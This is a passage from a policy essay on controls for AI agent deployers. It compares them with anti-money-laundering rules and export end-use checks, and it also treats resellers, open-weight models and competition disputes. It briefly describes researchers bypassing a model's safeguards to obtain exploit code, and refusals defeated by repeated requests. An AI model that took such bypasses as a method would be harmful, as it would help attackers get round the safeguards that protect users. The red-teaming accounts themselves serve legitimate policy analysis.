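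The cost estimate has some independent support. An annual LexisNexis survey put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. That total covers more than money laundering, though, and LexisNexis sells compliance services.

Seizure rates have a more serious problem, which is that they ignore deterrence. A system that deterred all money laundering would seize nothing. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the rules work by forcing criminals into costly detours, and Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) also think the rules probably discourage some crime. But Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more expensive. Their finding doesn't settle whether the rules deter laundering. *Can the AML system be evaluated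 without better data?* points out that there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder.

There is better evidence that reports help investigators. The Government Accountability Office surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six agencies about their work from 2015 through 2018, and 72% had used banks' reports in existing investigations. This doesn't mean that most reports are useful, and critics say that the vast majority of required reports go unused. Financial institutions filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. In one analysis, FinCEN started with 7,000 reports and found that 454 of them (about 6%) detailed transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions.

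One weakness of official evaluations is that they often measure whether a country has the right procedures. *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that FATF itself found that strong compliance didn't necessarily reduce crime. TD Bank's program looked adequate on paper while the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties and a cap on its assets.

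Reports about agents would probably also do more to help investigators than to stop attacks. They might help less than bank reports do, because money laundering usually follows another crime, and a report filed 30 days later can still lead investigators to the money. An agent can finish an attack in one night, so a developer would need to block the agent before filing the report.

Penalties could also lead developers to send the government many useless reports. If developers could be fined for missing a report but not for filing an unnecessary one, the developer in the earlier monitoring example would have a reason to report all of its roughly 500 false alarms without investigating them.

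### De-risking and small agent builders

In *de-risking*, banks drop whole groups of lawful customers instead of judging them individually. The Regulatory Review summarizes research by George Pavlidis, who found that rigid rules can lead banks to drop higher-risk clients and put heavy demands on nonprofits. Banks have also cut ties with entire countries, and South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it has not met FATF's standards.

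This can be rational for the bank, and it would be for a developer. Suppose a developer earns a $600 annual profit from each small builder of security agents, and one in 10,000 does something that costs the developer a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $5,000 per builder, so the developer would lose money by keeping them, even though almost all of them cause no trouble. A large customer that brings in $1 million a year would be worth keeping even if it were ten times as risky.

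With California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected cost in this example would be only $100, and the developer would keep the small builders. Fines as large as those on banks would make developers take the duty more seriously, but would also give them a reason to drop customers. Builders in countries that a developer considers risky would be especially likely to be dropped, as would new companies without a record. The developer might send these customers to large platforms, which would then decide who can build agents.

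Regulators have tried to reduce de-risking. In February 2025, FATF changed its standards to better promote financial inclusion (FATF, 2025), and FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025) reports that controls must be proportionate to risk. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would reserve enforcement for serious or systemic failures. A similar rule for AI would let a developer accept a small security company after a reasonable check without risking a large fine for one mistake. It would also help a careless developer defend a compliance program that it has documented but mostly not carried out.

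### Where the comparison fails

Banks need licenses and all have the same basic duties, so a launderer turned away by one bank should face similar checks at the next. US developers need no license to sell access to a model, so a customer can look for another developer with looser checks. Even in finance, stricter rules for banks pushed money toward less regulated businesses. Congress extended duties to money services businesses in 1994, but Judge and Kashyap report that their supervision is much weaker than that of banks, and compliance seems to be lower. An AI law would therefore need capable supervisors as well as broad coverage.

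Payments are also easier to compare than agents' work. A bank can compare a payment's amount, sender and recipient with those of millions of others, whereas an agent's request may contain a contract, some code and a vaguely named tool. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how customer checks designed for large training jobs would apply to huge numbers of small API requests, many generated by software.

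The comparison is weakest when an agent does harm by accident. If the invoice agent makes forty mistaken payments, a suspicious activity report would give investigators the name of the victim. A more suitable model is *adverse event reporting*, which hospitals and airlines use to collect structured information about what went wrong. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose such a system for AI, with reports from both developers and downstream users. A report on the mistaken payments could record that the agent had no nightly limit, and the developer could warn other firms with similar agents without treating any of them as suspects.

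## Export-control end-use checks as a model

Export controls are meant to keep a dangerous item from reaching the wrong user, whereas anti-money-laundering rules mostly apply after a crime has made money. Export controls also let the government check later where the item went. In June 2026 the US government applied them to two AI models, which provides some direct evidence of how they would work for businesses that build on such models.

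### How end-use controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military applications. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the intended use. A company might be free to ship a pump to a Canadian dairy but need a license to ship the same pump to a foreign plant suspected of making chemical weapons. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations that sellers generally can't supply without a license.

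The buyer may have to sign an *end-user statement*, in which it says how it will use the item and promises not to pass it on. A dishonest buyer can sign this attestation too, so sellers must also watch for *red flags*, which are signs that the stated use may be false. For example, the buyer's business may have no need for the product, or the buyer may turn down the training that normally comes with it. A seller who notices a red flag must resolve it before shipping. Refusing to look is no defense, because "knowledge" under the rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

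Under its *validated end-user* program, BIS vets a foreign company once, and suppliers can then ship approved items to that company without a license for each sale. BIS can withdraw this status, and in 2025 it announced that it would do so for three chip plants in China.

Government staff also visit customers, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) describes two types of visit. A pre-license check, before shipping, establishes whether the customer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification helps confirm that it is following the rules. Analysts use shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to choose high-risk shipments, then notify export control officers. If an officer can't complete a check, the exporter may face restrictions on shipping to that customer, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*. This gives exporters a reason to prefer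 customers who will allow checks.

A *deemed export* takes place within the United States. If a company in Texas shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on a US work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

### Staff, penalties and diverted chips

BIS has few people to make these visits. It had 25 export control officers abroad when it asked Congress for money to station more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Even if each of the 25 visited two customers a week, they would make only about 2,500 visits a year across all controlled products. The bureau's budget was $235 million in fiscal year 2026, and it requested $450 million for 2027 (Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau's investigators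 had more cases and leads than they could handle.

The State Department runs similar checks on weapons exports. Under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials choose cases that look risky, so this doesn't mean a similar share of all buyers break the rules.

AI chips are probably the best test of how much gets past the controls. In February 2026, the head of export enforcement, David Peters, told Congress about arrests in Texas and Florida for smuggling advanced chips (The Hans India, *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department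 in late 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. These cases are evidence that chips get past the controls, but they don't show how many, since smugglers who aren't caught don't appear in court records.

The controls can also be no stricter than the officials who grant the licenses. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Of these, 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had been delivered by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved.

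Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Peters still considers the maximum civil fine too low, at about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale. A seller who expected a $4 million profit on an illegal $10 million sale would face a fine of up to $20 million, so the fine alone would deter the seller only if the chance of getting caught were above one in five.

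### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatening civil and criminal penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, the company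 suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The administration later said it feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards. It also said that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible worry about a group linked to China, but relies on anonymous sources.

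In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, describing it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would, if the same standard applied to all developers, stop new model releases entirely. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also pointed to its other defenses, including its 30-day retention rule.

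Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little new ability, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. The government's best reply is that Fable 5 has Mythos-level hacking ability, so a broader bypass could do far more damage. But a ban on foreigners was poorly suited to that danger, because criminals in the United States could use the same bypass.

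The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Reports that Fable 5 came back on 18 June with nationality checks are wrong.

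According to The Next Web, Lutnick required Anthropic to look for security risks and fix them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments:

- give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards for testing
- tell it quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
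- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement also burdens ordinary deployers.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Letting one department act within hours is valuable in an emergency, but that speed also makes mistakes more likely. In this case, every customer not on the approved list lost access to the two models for more than two weeks.

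### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law supported this use of the letter. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the model's code nor its weights (the numbers it learned in training). BIS had said that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS also concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

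Commerce could answer that repeated access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on the replies. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts described earlier lend this some support. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the legal question was not resolved.

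Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November (ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*), and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January. At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

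On 19 November, without waiting for Congress to pass a pending bill, BIS published an interim rule on chips in foreign data centers. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this without the bill.

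Like the 2024 cloud proposal, the new rule is about computing power. It can apply to a foreign data center that supplies finished models to Chinese companies, but it doesn't seem to directly affect a deployer that uses a model hosted in the United States. It also formally withdrew the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled model weights. Even if the Remote Access Security Act passed, lawyers could still dispute whether a hosted model is a controlled item.

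### Compliance questions for deployers

The June order was addressed to Anthropic, but deployers had to work out where they used the two models. The National Law Review advised them to look beyond the people who log in to Claude. An internal tool, an agent or a vendor's product might call a restricted model through the API, and software that automatically picks the newest model might switch to a restricted one.

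Suppose the invoice firm had used Fable 5. When its agent started at two on Saturday morning, less than nine hours after the letter arrived, the model would have been unavailable. If the programmer had set up a fallback to the older Opus 4.8, the agent would have kept paying bills using a model she might never have tested with false account numbers. The National Law Review suggests checking internal policies, customer commitments and validation rules before switching, which is hard to do overnight.

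Anthropic would have faced a harder problem if it had reopened the models to Americans only. An agent has no nationality and runs with nobody at the keyboard. If its programmer is a Canadian on a work visa, she might count as a foreign user because she writes the prompts and reads the logs. Checking the passport of the person who opened the account wouldn't reveal this. The firm would have to list everyone who can instruct the agent or read its output. An agent platform with 5,000 business customers would have to get such a list from each one.

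The 26 June letter avoided this problem by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff, much as the validated end-user program does. For agents, this is far more practical than approving individual users. But it worked for about 100 large organizations that officials could judge one by one, and a 40-person firm would have had little chance of making the list.

### Which parts suit agents

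The duty to resolve red flags transfers well. An exporter has to resolve its doubts about a customer before it ships, whereas a bank can often report its suspicions and keep serving the customer. A developer could follow the exporter's rule when an account registered for paying invoices adds a network-scanning tool. Under the November rule, BIS also presumes that a supplier knows of a violation if a foreign data center refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its use of the chips. A similar presumption would discourage developers from accepting vague answers from agent builders.

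Developers would need to soften the rule to allow for false alarms. Stopping service to the 500 or so honest customers flagged in the earlier monitoring example would do more harm than delaying 500 shipments, because those customers' agents are already running. Developers could instead block only the new tool and give each customer a few days to explain it.

Developers could also adopt checks after the sale, which would be cheaper than flying an officer to Singapore. In a video call, the invoice firm could show that its $5,000 limit works and that someone can stop the agent. In the earlier example, a developer had to detect one false attestation in ten to make lying unprofitable. If it had 2,000 customers with high-autonomy agents, and its checks always exposed a false statement, it would need to check 200 of them a year at random. At four hours each, the checks would take 800 hours, or about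 half of one employee's time. A dishonest customer could still prepare a good demonstration, so the developer should give little notice and compare what it sees with the agent's recent traffic.

End-use checks are a weaker model for deciding which customers to refuse in advance. A chip that reaches the wrong buyer may run for years, so an exporter has one good chance to refuse. A developer can end access in seconds, so it can reasonably accept a customer it is unsure about, set tight limits and monitor use. This advantage disappears if the agent can finish an attack before anyone reviews the alert.

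Export controls also sort users mainly by country and military connection. If the invoice firm bought from an American developer and employed only Americans, it could keep paying the wrong accounts overnight without breaking any export rule.

The main difference is how fast the end use can change. A license describes what the buyer will do with an item, and a chip-etching machine will probably still be used to etch chips a year later. An agent can reconcile invoices and, five minutes later, search for passwords using the same model and account. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer that requires authorization. A developer that required authorization whenever an agent's instructions changed would have to approve prompts one at a time.

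An approval for an agent should therefore cover its tools and the systems it can reach, as in the access tiers described earlier. The security company's approval would cover its scanning tools and its clients' networks.

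## Resellers, rival suppliers and open-weight models

Such an approval binds the security company only while it buys from the developer that granted the approval. The company could instead get the same model through a cloud platform, switch its agent to a rival developer's model, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Buying through a cloud platform

A deployer that buys through a reseller must still follow the developer's rules. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Google's platform, and Google monitors use to enforce them. The strictest conditions apply to what Google calls Advanced AI, which includes every version of Fable and Mythos. Someone with authority to bind the customer must accept an extra addendum for each project, and Google keeps logs of all prompts and replies for up to 30 days. If another company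 resells Google's service, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also binds that company, and "use" of the models then means "resale and/or supply".

Reselling mainly changes who holds the records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through its Bedrock platform. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies a model developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer doesn't see customers' prompts. A Bedrock customer who wants Fable 5 normally has to choose a setting that permits human review. Amazon then keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any reviewing, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

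These arrangements have changed quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. By late November, AWS called that setting "legacy" and said that AWS shared no content with model providers. In late August, Google still required customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, according to its page. Bedrock's June setting and Google's August requirement both differ from Anthropic's description, in which the stored data stayed with the cloud platform. A law firm with strict confidentiality duties would need to check the reseller's current settings as well as the developer's announcements.

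Resale also splits the evidence of misuse between the developer and the reseller. Suppose Anthropic bans the security company, and its owners open a Bedrock account under a new company name. Amazon could recognize them only if it checked who owned the new company and knew whom Anthropic had banned. An attacker could also send half its requests directly to Anthropic and half through Bedrock, so each company would see only half of the requests. A developer could reduce this problem by exchanging alerts and lists of banned owners with its resellers. This would be easier than negotiating with thousands of deployers, because there are only a few large cloud platforms.

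Amazon can ask customers how they use Bedrock and may suspend those who don't reply. It sends the questions to the email address on the account. If the invoice firm's account still had the address of a programmer who left last year, the firm could miss the questions and be suspended, which could stop its supplier payments.

### Switching to a rival developer

A large company can make changing suppliers almost as simple as editing a setting. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, PayPal, does this. PayPal's applications send their requests to an internal gateway in whichever supplier's format they already use. The gateway verifies the caller's identity, looks up the requested model in a registry, and then checks whether the caller may use it. It attaches PayPal's key for the supplier, translates the request into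 that supplier's format, and translates the reply back. An administrator can move an application to another supplier by changing the registry, without changing the application's code.

In September 2026 the gateway handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write) across more than 100 models. In a benchmark, it added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request. Some of the models are open-weight ones on PayPal's own servers, and an application's code doesn't have to specify where its model runs. The same small edit may therefore be enough to move an agent from a model whose developer monitors its use to one whose use no developer can see.

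The benchmark measured speed but not whether an agent behaves the same after a switch. The invoice firm would have to adjust its prompts and repeat its tests with altered account numbers. If that took 40 hours at $75 an hour, switching would cost $3,000. Spending four hours on a developer's forms would cost $300, so the firm would probably comply. A company with a gateway and automated tests might switch an agent in an afternoon, while its lawyers could spend weeks on the developer's new conditions. The retention dispute fits this pattern, since large customers objected and Anthropic's main rival quickly offered them an alternative.

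Gateways also weaken identity checks. PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers, but a supplier that checks its customer learns only that the customer is PayPal. But PayPal can link each request to an employee or a registered application, and it can restrict a new model to selected users. A model developer could make such restrictions a condition of access to its most dangerous models. A customer that already runs a gateway could comply at little extra cost.

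Switching suppliers helps a deployer only if the new supplier's conditions are looser. The security company would gain little by moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, because both vet customers who want help with authorized attacks. Common rules among suppliers could also make it less useful to switch to avoid other conditions, but they raise questions of competition law.

### How far open-weight models lag

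The open-weight route matters more if open-weight models are nearly as good as the ones that developers control. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

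Epoch's test is lenient. It resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch also warns that its figure may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

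Other general measures vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged by 3.4 months on a different index. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) later rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier. The choice of tests probably explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, although some hosting companies may run open-weight models badly, making the models look worse than they are.

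In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. On 70 narrow tasks, such as analyzing a program or exploiting a website, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, which are closer to what an agent does, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

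The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is a slightly longer lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks as of 16 October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap is growing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar figure of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, based on how long the same tasks take human experts.

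Measuring a model's lag in months can obscure a large difference in what an agent can finish. In one of UK AISI's simulations, an agent attacks a company network in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used this simulation to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

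There is much less evidence about how many agent builders use open-weight models. Almost all 30 agents in the 2025 survey described at the start ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but that survey left out companies' internal tools, where the privacy of a self-hosted model is especially attractive. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, but this does not show how many builders use those models.

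### Which controls reach which deployments

Ansari examines twenty controls on models in use, including account identification, output filters, rate limits and off-switches. Major providers already run the technology behind fifteen of them. That count describes commercial services, and Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

Even on commercial services, how well the controls work depends on who is trying to defeat them. Ansari considers four adversaries (the developer, the deployer, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it) at three levels of capability, for twelve combinations. Ansari rates output filtering adequate in two of them, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. Signed records of an agent's tool calls are rated adequate in five and inadequate in none. No control is rated adequate against a deployer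 with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model but may leave controls outside it intact.

The table applies this reasoning to a deployer's choice of supplier.

| Where the model runs | Who can check the customer | Who can search its requests | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer | The developer | The developer, within its retention terms | The developer |
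| With a cloud reseller | The reseller | Mainly the reseller | The reseller, possibly at the developer's request |
| Open-weight model with a hosting company | The host | The host, if it keeps records | The host, though the customer can take the same model elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | No outside supplier of the model | No outside supplier of the model | No outside supplier of the model |

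A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still has a supplier that could check the deployer. But hosts have less reason to be strict, because customers can get the same model from a competitor. Amazon, for example, stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for 30 days, but doesn't do this for OpenAI's open-weight models on the same platform.

Government reviews may leave a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk apparently don't cover open-weight models so far.

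Controls at the point of action, such as a daily limit set by the invoice firm's bank, work equally well whoever supplies the model.

### Whether controls only displace risk

Critics can argue that a developer's restrictions mostly move dangerous users to systems that nobody monitors. Ansari cites related arguments from Alexander, who thinks capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete, and Gomes, who thinks restricting those models would only move the risk elsewhere unless governments also controlled hardware.

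Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer's refusals remove 100 units of expected harm from its own service, and 60% of the people it refuses switch to a substitute. If the substitute causes 70% as much harm as the developer's service would have, those people still cause 42 units of harm and the refusals prevent a net 58. If it causes 150% as much because nobody monitors it, they cause 90 units and the refusals prevent a net 10. At this switching rate, the refusals no longer reduce total harm once the substitute causes about 167% as much.

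This calculation assumes that the people who switch are no more dangerous than the people who give up, but determined attackers are probably more likely to switch. If the 60% who switch caused 90 of the 100 units of harm, the refusals would prevent 37 units with the weaker substitute and add 35 with the unmonitored one.

The results for Kimi K3 suggest that an open-weight substitute is weaker at long attacks, which favors the lower figure. But an attacker can keep using it indefinitely. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts after it detected the hacking campaign, while nobody could have withdrawn a model running on the group's own servers. The model's safeguards would offer little protection either. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

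One reply to the displacement argument is that most deployers aren't trying to evade anything. The invoice firm has no reason to switch models to escape a spending limit that protects its own money. The argument is stronger when a developer turns away honest customers. The identity check in the earlier example stopped about 2,000 of them. If 60% moved to self-hosted models, about 1,200 would lose any help the developer gave them in spotting stolen keys and malfunctioning agents. A developer could avoid some of this loss by offering a limited service to customers it is unsure about instead of refusing them.

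Even a few months' delay can be valuable. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Glasswing's partners reported finding at least 129,000 vulnerabilities in under four months. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. Epoch reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Z.ai itself had treated a short delay as useful and held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

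Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. If Papadatos is right, a delay helps most when developers use it to get fixes to organizations that are slow to update.

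Many deployers also seem willing to pay for a managed service. UK AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. Yet Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes demand for American companies' models as massive. Customers who accept such a price difference would probably accept a short form or a spending limit, but they might be less patient with sudden interruptions. A firm that lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June has a good reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw, even if it has nothing to hide.

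Better evidence could show which side is closer to the truth. Developers could ask rejected applicants, a few months later, which model they now use. Companies with gateways could check where their requests went when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 or required 30-day retention. If most of the traffic moved to other closed models, fears about unmonitored substitutes would look exaggerated, at least for ordinary businesses. These checks wouldn't cover criminals, so researchers would also need incident reports that record whether an attacker used an API account or an open-weight model. If attacks through APIs fell after a developer tightened its rules and attacks with open-weight models rose by as much, that would support the displacement argument. But the victim often won't know which kind of model the attacker used, and in the Spanish case the data protection agency hasn't named the model.

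## Competition law and developers' power over agent builders

Some customers a developer turns away are also its competitors. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, and both supply models to businesses that sell rival coding agents. The security company in the earlier examples is in a similar position, because OpenAI also sells security products.

This is the basis of an objection to most of the controls discussed so far. A developer that decides who may run a high-autonomy agent also decides which rivals get its model and on what terms, and it learns about their business. If the security company fills in an identity form and attests to its tools and spending limits, the developer gets a description of a competing product. The developer might never show that description to its own product team, but the security company couldn't check that.

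### Three disputes over access

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice and had wanted to keep paying for full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to reserve it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and another company bought Windsurf, which soon regained direct access to Claude.

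The second dispute was about price. Individual subscribers pay Anthropic a flat monthly fee, which costs heavy users much less than paying for each API request. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools, such as OpenCode, that used these subscriptions by posing as Claude Code. In April it stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agents such as OpenClaw, though subscribers could still pay for that use separately. Anthropic said it hadn't designed subscriptions for the way these tools use the model. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then shutting out open-source tools.

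Suppose a programmer's agent uses $600 worth of Claude a month at API prices, and a subscription costs $200. The programmer pays $200 with Claude Code and $600 with a rival tool that runs on the same model, so the rival has to be worth $400 a month more to the programmer.

The third case began on 14 August 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models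 from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* identifies xAI's violation as distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

OpenAI also cited its growing responsibility for how customers would use Astra, then unreleased, and refused to give Cursor any future models. Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor's users could also have reached OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through a cloud platform.

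OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

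### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Anthropic openly gave commercial or technical reasons in the first two cases and didn't claim that Windsurf or OpenClaw was dangerous. These cases show that developers use access against competitors, or at least in ways that hurt them, but not that they use safety as a pretext.

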